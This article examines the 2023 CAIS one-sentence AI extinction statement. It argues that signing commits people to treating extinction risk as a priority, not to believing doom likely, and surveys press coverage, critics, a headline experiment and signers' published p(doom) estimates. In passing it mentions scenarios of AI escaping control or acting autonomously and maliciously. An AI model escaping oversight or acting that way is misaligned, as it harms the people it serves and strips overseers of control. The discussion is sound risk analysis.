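# The 2023 AI extinction statement and the belief that its signers think AI doom is likely

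## What the statement says and what signing it commits a person to

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence open letter about artificial intelligence (AI) and human extinction. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to put this risk "alongside" others that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives had signed it by the day of release, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. CAIS has since added more names.

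The statement contains no estimate of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, so it doesn't prove that its signers think this will probably happen, though people often cite it as proof. It may still be fair to guess that they think so, but that guess needs separate evidence.

In this section, extinction means the death of all humans, so a disaster that a few thousand people survive does not count. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and also outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. P(doom) is a person's own guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but people differ on which catastrophe and what period they mean. Someone could put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the chance of existential catastrophe at any date at 30%, and give either number as their p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes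 such figures as gut feeling. "Likely" means more probable than not.

### The text and the people who signed it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* opens with a short preamble that gives two reasons for publishing it. First, people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and a succinct statement might overcome that obstacle and open up discussion. Second, the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take some of those risks seriously, so that each person knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it too. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the New York Times that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then worried only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Both aims concern people's willingness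 to speak about the risks, not how likely they think the risks are.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists the signers under two labels, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The first group includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) for their work on neural networks. The second includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu. The longer list that CAIS later posted also includes a former prime minister of Nepal, a former president of Estonia, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, professors of climate science and infectious disease, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, and the musician Grimes. CAIS verified signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta had signed at the time of release, according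 to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

A signer who studies nuclear policy or epidemics may know no more about AI than any other well-read outsider, so that person's signature is weak evidence about the odds of an AI disaster. It is better evidence that experts on pandemics and nuclear weapons do not find it absurd to compare AI with those risks.

Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or remedies but shared a general concern. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He gave Fortune a similar reason, quoted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), that people object to small details in a longer text. CAIS could learn from a recent letter by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which in March 2023 had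 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That letter drew over a thousand signatures but few from the leading labs, and Altman criticised it. Meyer suspects that the CAIS statement's lack of detail attracted the chief executives, since a sentence without policies left their options open.

Whatever the motive, a text written this way is biased toward weaker wording, because it has to be acceptable to the most cautious person whose name the organisers want. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #14* (2023), George McGowan said that the strength of the statement depends on the important signer with the lowest estimate of the risk. If so, the wording gives a lower bound on the signers' views and almost no information about the average or the top of the range. Some signers may well think extinction is likely, but the wording would be the same if none of them did.

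### Phrase by phrase

"Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller, which people can do to a small risk as well as a large one. When the statement appeared, the economist Garett Jones remarked that cutting a small risk in half is still mitigating it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and signed the statement, agrees that the word leaves room for a very small risk and replies "that's the point," because nobody has to think the risk is very high to find it worth reducing. But a person who puts the chance at zero could not honestly sign, since the word presupposes that there is some risk to reduce.

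The phrase "the risk of extinction" leaves less room for interpretation. Jones thought the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war meant the statement covered a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz answers that the word "extinction" is not ambiguous. He is right about the text, but not every signer focused on that word. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, later wrote that he had focused on the comparisons instead.

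The phrase "from AI" covers any way AI could lead to the death of everyone, such as an autonomous system escaping control or a person using AI to design a pathogen. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, an AI professor argued that the drafters should have been more specific, because wording this open is bound to cause alarm. That is a fair complaint about public communication, and readers indeed cannot tell from the statement how AI would cause extinction. They cannot tell when, either, since "AI" could mean the systems of 2023 or those of 2060. Hendrycks spoke of dangers from future AIs in the press release, but people signed only the statement.

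The "a" in "a global priority" leaves room for other priorities, and some people close to the statement would now go further. David Krueger, the AI researcher who first proposed a one-sentence text, argues for an "overriding" priority in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), which is a stronger claim than the one hundreds of people signed. Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger, found the statement close to a truism, since reducing the risk of extinction from anything should surely be a global priority. He exaggerates a little, because nobody wants a global programme against risks that are practically nil. But he recognises that the statement is easy to agree with largely because it concerns extinction, and that agreeing with it requires assuming little about how likely extinction is.

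The last phrase puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three, though CAIS headed its press release with a stronger phrase about scale. This grouping is an odd choice if the message was that doom is likely, because governments prepare for pandemics and negotiate over warheads without believing that either will probably cause human extinction.

A signer accepts that some risk of extinction from AI exists, that reducing it deserves worldwide effort, and that it belongs with two dangers that already receive such effort. Signing does not commit anyone to a probability, a date, a mechanism or a policy. Individual signers have said more elsewhere. Hendrycks, for example, told Australia's public broadcaster that AI poses "serious risks of human extinction" (ABC, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). Calling the risks serious goes a little further than the statement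 does, and he was speaking for himself.

### Priority claims and probability claims

The popular reading conflates a claim about priority, which concerns whether a problem deserves effort, with a claim about probability, which concerns how likely an event is. Preventing an improbable event can be a priority if the harm would be great enough. People often fit smoke alarms, for instance, in houses that will almost certainly never burn down.

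The usual way to connect the two is to multiply. The expected deaths from a danger are its probability times the number of people it would kill. With a world population of about 8 billion, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| A disaster that kills a million people | 50% | 1 million | 500,000 |
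| Human extinction | 1 in 16,000 | 8 billion | 500,000 |
| Human extinction | 1 in a billion | 8 billion | 8 |

Extinction is very unlikely in the first row, while the smaller disaster in the second has a 50% chance of happening. Yet the expected deaths from extinction are 160 times higher. The two are equal only when the chance of extinction falls to about one in 16,000. A person who is 99% sure that AI will not kill everyone can therefore sign the statement in good faith, and by this arithmetic has strong reason to.

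Some signers reason this way. Bengio told Fortune (2025) that events like extinction are so bad that even a 1% chance of one would be unacceptable. He was using 1% as an example of a low probability, not as his forecast.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a more careful case for treating extinction risk as a priority, without giving a probability of his own. Jacob Tsimerman, a signer who won the Fields Medal in 2026, announced straight afterwards that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, and he asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed. He argues that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This figure is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from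 5% to 4.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the current risk, and that risk were 5%, the expected number would still be about 400,000. Gowers writes that he joined because he does not really know how much he ought to worry, and with the stakes this high he wants more people thinking about it.

Gowers's version improves on the table in one respect, because it counts the change that effort would bring about rather than the size of the danger. Halving a 1% risk would save 40 million lives in expectation, while effort spent on a 90% risk that nobody can alter would save none. A large number of expected deaths therefore doesn't by itself make a risk a priority. It is a reason to look for remedies, but it doesn't show that any exist, or that money spent on them would do more good than the same money spent on vaccines. Gowers makes his own claim conditional, and he reports that Tsimerman readily concedes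 that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory. The statement assumes that mitigation is possible, which seems reasonable, but a critic can reject that assumption without disputing anybody's p(doom).

Another worry is that multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of lives at stake could justify a global effort even if the chance were tiny. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging: a stranger promises an astronomically large reward, or threatens an astronomically large harm, and the calculation favours handing over your wallet however unlikely the story is. Mowshowitz denies that the statement depends on such tiny chances, because even the low end of plausible estimates is, in his view, high enough. The bottom row of the table partly supports him. Counting only people now alive, a one-in-a-billion chance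 of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and nobody would call that a global priority. But the problem returns if future generations also count. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives (a number picked for illustration). Then the same one-in-a-billion chance amounts to an expected loss of ten million lives, and almost any probability would justify a global effort.

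But Mowshowitz's defence works because he thinks the probability is not tiny, so a sensible signer must think it is above some rough lower limit. Signing therefore suggests a belief that the chance is too big to ignore. For most people that might mean one in a thousand or one in a hundred, which is far below likely.

### Must a priority be urgent?

On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. They write that Covid was still spreading and the invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, but they question whether extinction from AI is equally pressing. They argue that if the signers believe existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres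 at once and hand everything to national governments, and the researchers should call for the elimination of these systems instead of trying to make them safe. If the signers do not believe this, the harms AI already does, such as growing inequality and the power it gives governments and corporations, should come first.

Lazar and colleagues suspect that the second case is true. They think most signers believe that runaway AI is some way off and needs a scientific advance that no one can anticipate. This is a guess, not based on a survey. It is still telling that these critics of the statement did not think the signers expected to die soon, and their complaint depends on the signers not expecting to. But the guess doesn't show that signers think a catastrophe is unlikely, because a person can think that one is decades away and also likely.

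A technologist who hosts a podcast on human-level AI soon posted a reply, *Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority* (2023), on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It makes three points relevant to the objection. First, societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power, but not from extinction. Second, leading figures expected human-level AI within decades (Hassabis within one, Hinton within two), and because the problem may be extremely hard, work has to begin long before the danger arrives. Third, on the data centres, no company can solve the problem by stopping alone, because a less careful rival would take the lead and the world would be in more danger than before, so the remedy has to be international.

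The second point seems strongest to me because it shows what the objection gets wrong. Work on a distant harm can be urgent if it takes long enough.

Bill McKibben, the environmentalist, gave Meyer a similar reason for signing. He had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might act on one of these problems in time. The point about data centres explains only why one company would not stop alone. The heads of three leading companies signed the same sentence on the same day and could have called for a joint halt, but the sentence they signed contains no policy.

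Warnings made in 2026 don't show what the same people believed about timing when they signed in May 2023, and their views then may have been quite different. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Bengio warned of extinction by such machines within ten years. That September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that current systems could not yet cause such a loss of control, though Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

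## How news reports and critics described the statement

None of ten full-length news reports from the week of the statement contains a claim that its signers think extinction is likely. Most people who know of the statement probably learned of it from the news, so the belief that its signers expect doom may still have started there. Reporters did change the statement's sentence, and some of those changes make the belief easier to understand.

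### From a priority to a forecast

Abdul's *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (2023), in the Guardian, came closest to the statement's wording. The headline of Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for Australia's public broadcaster, also kept the claim about priority, though Vincent described the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison".

The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* left out the call to make the risk a priority and presented extinction as a possibility. That is a fair inference, since people don't call for work on a danger they think is impossible. Allen's *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, in the Daily Mail, also used "could". The word covers any probability from one in a million to near certainty, so it doesn't give readers the odds. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*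 (2023) was the only one of the ten reports to point out that the statement doesn't specify how severe its signers think the risks are.

Reporters also added timing, though the statement itself doesn't favor one timeframe over another. Roose wrote in the New York Times that AI "might one day" pose an existential threat. NPR's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) began with AI models that "could soon" be smarter and more powerful than people.

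Many headline writers turned the statement's "alongside" into a claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. The bluntest version was the Washington Post's, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). Fortune published Bove's *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'* (2023), whose full headline called the risk "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare". Business Insider ran Gendron's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (2023). Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made the same comparison but included "global priority" in the line below the headline. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* also made the comparison, but with "could".

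"On par" is ambiguous in these headlines. AI might match nuclear war in the attention it deserves, the number of people it could kill or how probable it is, and the statement is only about attention. A Sky News report, reposted as Newsio's *Artificial intelligence is similar extinction risk as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), leaned towards probability by describing AI as posing "a similar risk of human extinction". Even that would leave extinction well short of likely, because few people think that a pandemic or a nuclear war will probably kill everybody. But readers in May 2023 had just lived through Covid, and those who heard that AI was on par with pandemics may have confused the chance of a pandemic with the chance of extinction.

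Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* came closer to presenting the statement as a forecast. It opened with signers warning that AI has "as much of a possibility" of causing extinction as pandemics and nuclear war. It later called the statement "a fear-mongering prediction about the future" that assumes nothing can slow AI development. The one-sentence statement makes no prediction and doesn't mention the pace of AI development.

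The subheading of Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* says the signers are proclaiming that we face an "extinction crisis". The quotation marks suggest that someone used the phrase, but it is not in the statement, its preamble or the press release. "Crisis" also implies that something is already under way, whereas the statement describes a risk, which may never materialise. The article itself refers more mildly to "potential existential risks".

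| What the sentence became | Report | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A priority | Abdul, Guardian | "should be global priority" |
| A priority | Vincent, ABC Australia | "should be a global priority" |
| A possibility | BBC | "could lead to extinction" |
| A possibility | Roose, New York Times | "might one day pose an existential threat" |
| A possibility | Allen, Daily Mail | "could wipe out humanity" |
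| A risk of unstated size | DW | "warn of 'risk of extinction'" |
| A danger equal to nuclear war | The Spokesman-Review, from the Washington Post | "on par with nukes" |
| A danger equal to nuclear war | Bove, Fortune | "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare" |
| A danger equal to nuclear war | CBS News | "on the scale of nuclear war or pandemics" |
| Close to a forecast | NPR | "we're-on-the-brink-of-crisis statement" |
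| Close to a forecast | Popular Science | "facing an 'extinction crisis'" |
| Close to a forecast | Vice | "fear-mongering prediction" |

News outlets ran the Associated Press story under different headlines. One paper used *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (Associated Press, 2023), while the Utah station KSL used *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* on its site. Matt O'Brien's longer version for the agency began with a warning about "the perils that artificial intelligence poses to humankind", which is vaguer than either headline.

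Nine of the ten full-length reports printed the whole statement, so readers could check the paraphrase against it. CBS News quoted only fragments and remarked that the letter doesn't explain how the signers "foresee AI developing into an existential threat". The word "foresee" suggests that the signers expect this to happen, and readers couldn't check that against the full statement from that report alone.

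### What the critics were answering

Seven of the ten reports included some dissent. The BBC, Allen, The Spokesman-Review, Vice and Popular Science named critics of the statement, while Roose and O'Brien summarised the views of unnamed critics. CBS News, NPR and DW quoted nobody who disagreed with it.

Some of this dissent predated the statement. Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, had told the Washington Post the week before that AI harms were not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". The BBC reused an earlier remark by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such disasters. Reporters were fitting the statement into an existing argument about doom, and I suspect readers took in that argument along with the statement.

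The language of prediction came mostly from the statement's opponents. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that AI researchers mostly responded to "these prophecies of doom" with a face palm. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that it was misleading to put existential risk from AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", because millions of people already suffer from those. The statement doesn't mention climate change. Her objection is a reason to doubt that AI is as pressing as a danger already doing harm, but it doesn't show that the signers made a forecast.

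Other critics questioned the signers' motives. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The Los Angeles Times (2023) repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's argument that apocalyptic talk about AI's power served Altman's marketing. It also repeated the tech writer Alex Kantrowitz's suspicion that the campaign was linked to executives' calls for regulation. PC Gamer joked about the industry's warning against itself with the headline "AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry before all human life is extinguished by the AI industry". If Baker is right, though, the popular belief that the signers think doom is likely is doubtful, because people who are merely advertising their products don't expect those products to kill them.

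It is also hard to find later retellings that explicitly say the signers think doom is likely. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who disagreed with the signers, described them in June 2023 as people who "fear that AI could trigger human extinction", in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*. The editors of Nature complained that year of "fearmongering narratives", a phrase that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a discussion of how people assess such risks. Their complaint was about the narratives' effect, and it didn't attribute any estimate of likelihood to anyone. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to take the danger seriously, has an incentive to make the signers sound certain, but it too writes in *What is AI Extinction Risk?* that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) "could" wipe out humanity.

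Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 statement, used a stronger phrase when commenting on a later statement about superintelligence. In The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, he says that the technology's own developers see "a significant chance" of it causing human extinction, which could still mean well under 50%.

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, from 2025, comes closest to the misreading. Its subheading begins "Many people believe AI will one day cause human extinction", and its opening paragraph reports that researchers call extinction "a plausible outcome" before mentioning the statement, which it misdates to 2024. The subheading attributes the stronger claim to unnamed people rather than to the researchers, but a hurried reader could easily merge the two groups. So readers seem to have mostly inferred, with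 help from headlines, that the signers think doom is likely, rather than being told so by reporters.

### The organiser's share

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the statement, encouraged some of this coverage. It headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", so careless journalism alone can't explain the "on par" headlines. At least one signer, Schneier, was surprised by the headlines.

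The rest of the release is worded more carefully. Hendrycks says that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence", and that the world needs "the same level of effort" it put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. That is a claim about priority, and a headline about effort would have matched the statement better. The release also cites a poll on public fears of AI and compares the moment with the early debates over atomic energy. Hendrycks made a similar comparison with O'Brien, about physicists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison explains why people might act early, but since the bomb did get built, it may also suggest that the danger is coming.

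Hendrycks's most quoted remark came in the interview with Roose. He said it was a common misconception that there are only "a handful of doomers", and that many people would privately "express concerns about these things". "Doomer" usually means someone who expects doom, but a person with concerns may put the chance at 2%. Hendrycks went from doomers to people with concerns in two sentences, and Popular Science reprinted both. Anyone who took him literally would conclude that the 350 signers were doomers who had gone public.

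Elsewhere he was more guarded. He told O'Brien that nobody was saying the ChatGPT of 2023 caused these concerns, and he told Vincent that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", which refers to what people could lose, however likely the loss is. But in an email to the Washington Post he called the issue "underemphasized relative to the actual level of threat", which suggests he had a view about how big the threat is, though he gave no figure.

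Nello Cristianini, an AI professor, objected to the statement's open wording. The Conversation first published his essay, Freethink also carried it, and Gizmodo ran it as *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*. He writes that he has met many of the signers and thinks they mean well, but that the statement is "bound to create alarm" because it comes without a scenario. He looked for one on the CAIS website, which listed eight categories of risk, and could see how only weaponisation might lead to extinction. Even there, the main example was chemical weapons, which are already banned. He adds that Altman, asked twice in the US Senate for his worst case, spoke only of "significant harm to the world". Cristianini thinks it is up to the people who make the claim to explain it.

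The statement doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction, so readers have little to go on except who signed and how worried they seem. That encourages guesses about how likely the signers think extinction is. Within a day or so, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told reporters that people would be "concerned by the reports" and that he wanted them to feel reassured.

### An experiment on headlines

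In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such coverage affects readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

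One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be.

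The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
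| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines had a small effect on people's views, a rise of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the distance from bottom to top. Critics such as Luccioni and Baker had feared that talk of extinction would distract the public from present harms, but the results give little support to that fear. The one sizeable drop, in the second study, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the third. The experiments tested only members of the public, so such talk may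 still distract regulators and editors.

The evidence on the popular reading is less direct. For the "capability" question, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each harm, and Hoes and Gilardi concede that this may mix up likelihood and impact. Participants also reported their own beliefs, not what they thought the experts believed. Still, participants in the third study rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate harms, so reading about extinction doesn't seem to convince people that it is probable.

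Hoes and Gilardi themselves come close to misreading the statement as evidence that its signers think AI doom is likely. They describe one side of the debate as focused on "doomsday predictions" and cite the statement as a prominent expression of that side's views, though the only probability in that passage is a survey median of 5%.

### A number in September 2026

More than three years after the statement, a researcher at a leading company did put a number on the risk of extinction, and it reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's complaint was that the safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. Coxon also said that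 researchers who see the hazards carry on because they think a rival would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He spoke for his colleagues only in saying that AI could kill all humans, and gave the probability as his own estimate. That estimate is much more specific than anything in the 2023 statement, since it includes an outcome, a timeframe and a lower bound, but it has no upper bound, so it doesn't show whether he thinks extinction is likely. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

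According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and many people took Hubinger's reply for either a gaffe or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Critics had voiced the same suspicion of marketing in 2023. Much of the audience seems not to have known that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

Axios attributes the reaction to a difference in how people hear probabilities. In a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside compare it with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where 10% would be intolerable. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger could sensibly refuse to fly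 on those terms, even though the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen.

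## What signers have said about the odds

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement even though he doesn't think AI threatens human extinction. In a blog post of 1 June 2023, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He wrote that he had assumed the statement meant this too, and he was surprised by the headlines.

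He had read the sentence as a comparison. A month before signing, he had given a talk about technologies becoming too powerful for the institutions that govern them, and he still had that argument in mind. It seemed to him that pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI belonged in "the same bucket", and that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He later admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and decided that he should learn not to sign group statements. The Center for AI Safety still had his name on its list in 2024.

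Nobody knows how many other signers read the sentence the way Schneier did. But his case shows that signing doesn't prove someone was even slightly worried about extinction, because people can misread what they sign.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, is a more typical signer with a low estimate, because he did think there was some risk. He had written that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for a forecast, and Mowshowitz asked him why his estimate was "merely" 2%.

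Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023, two months before he signed the statement, that his estimate depended heavily on the question. Even before AI, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from any cause, well above 2%. He expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, since it would be part of everything people do. But he gave only about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in causing human extinction, and he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity.

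### The published estimates

Many other signers have given figures. Many of these appear in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and in *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*. Both compilers want readers to worry, so they had little reason to look for low numbers. The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) has Hinton's most quoted estimate. Other figures come from podcasts, including Doom Debates, whose host asks guests for their p(doom).

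Most of the people in the table were on the Center for AI Safety's list of signers in 2024. The evidence that Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo signed comes from *If Anyone Builds It*, which names them as signers.

| Signer | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition | Where and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Above zero, "big enough to take seriously" | Unspecified | None | MD Meets interview, October 2025 |
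| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Above zero | Unspecified | None | Hard Fork podcast, February 2024 |
| Scott Aaronson | About 2% | Extinction, with the generative AI race as a central cause | None | Aaronson's blog, March 2023 |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | Any way humans doom themselves in which AI plays a causal role | Depends on the definition of doom | Video interview, October 2026 |
| Lex Fridman, podcaster | About 10% | Unspecified | None | His own podcast, June 2025 |
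| Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum | 12% | Unspecified | None | Doom Debates, August 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Within three decades | The Guardian, December 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Above 50% | "The existential threat" | His own view, before allowing for other people's | Public Q&A, June 2024 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Unspecified | None | New York Times, December 2023 |
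| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios, September 2025 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | "Turns out catastrophic" | Partly rests on the odds of human-level AI within a decade | ABC Australia, July 2023 |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | Interview, 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | His blog, April 2023 |
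| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Within ten years of the same kind of AI | His blog, April 2023 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Online Q&A, 2011 |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | 10–90% | Unspecified | None | Interview, 2023 |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | 50% | AI "wiping us all out" | No time limit | Public comment, 2024 |
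| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70% | "AI doom" | None | Public comment, 2023 |
| David Krueger | 75% | Unspecified | None | Smart Cookies podcast, undated |
| Dan Hendrycks, CAIS | Above 80% | Unspecified | None | Public comment, 2023 |
| David Duvenaud, University of Toronto | 85% | Unspecified | None | Doom Debates, April 2025 |

In 2015 Altman said that "AI will most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*. Taken literally, the remark means he thought doom was likely, but it sounds more like a joke, and he made it eight years before he signed the statement. In the 2025 interview he would say only that the probability was above zero.

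People also repeat old estimates as if they were new. Legg gave his in 2011, but the same collection lists it under 2025, quoting a post that presents it as current. He may still hold that view, but the post isn't evidence that he does.

Few signers have given comparable figures more than once. Hendrycks said in 2023 that he had been at about 20% two years earlier, so most of his increase may have come before he signed. Buterin's estimate rose slightly, from about 10% in late 2023 to 12% in 2025, as did Kokotajlo's, from 70% to a range of 70–80%. Aaronson went from 2% to as much as 50%, but his later answer covers a far wider set of outcomes. Amodei now gives the top of his old range, again for a loosely described outcome. Christiano's recent comments contain no percentage. According to Axios, he wrote in September 2026 that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently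 if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

### Why an average would mislead

The average of the estimates in the table depends mostly on who is included. Using midpoints for ranges, Hinton (15%), Amodei (17.5%), Bengio (20%), Aaronson (2%) and Hendrycks (80%) average about 27%. Adding Kokotajlo and Duvenaud raises the average to 41%. The figures also measure different things, so averaging them doesn't settle whether signers think AI doom is likely.

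Krakovna, for instance, was answering a question about the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100, which could happen in a disaster that most people survive. Christiano's two figures show how much one person's estimate depends on the outcome in question. At least 26 of his 46 percentage points are futures in which humanity has permanently lost something important but most people do not die within those ten years. Quoting the 46% as his chance of extinction gives a figure more than twice his estimate that most people will die, and that estimate includes futures in which some people survive.

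Legg and Christiano both give odds for the period after a certain kind of AI arrives, so turning their figures into forecasts for a calendar year would also require estimating when or whether it will arrive. Bengio included some of that in his figure. He told the ABC that he put a 50% chance on human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50% chance on AI or people then turning the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying those gives over 25%, so he must have taken something else into account to reach 20%.

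Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* gives a similar warning about comparing estimates. It groups people by whether they think external control of AI can work, which is probably more informative than ranking them by percentage.

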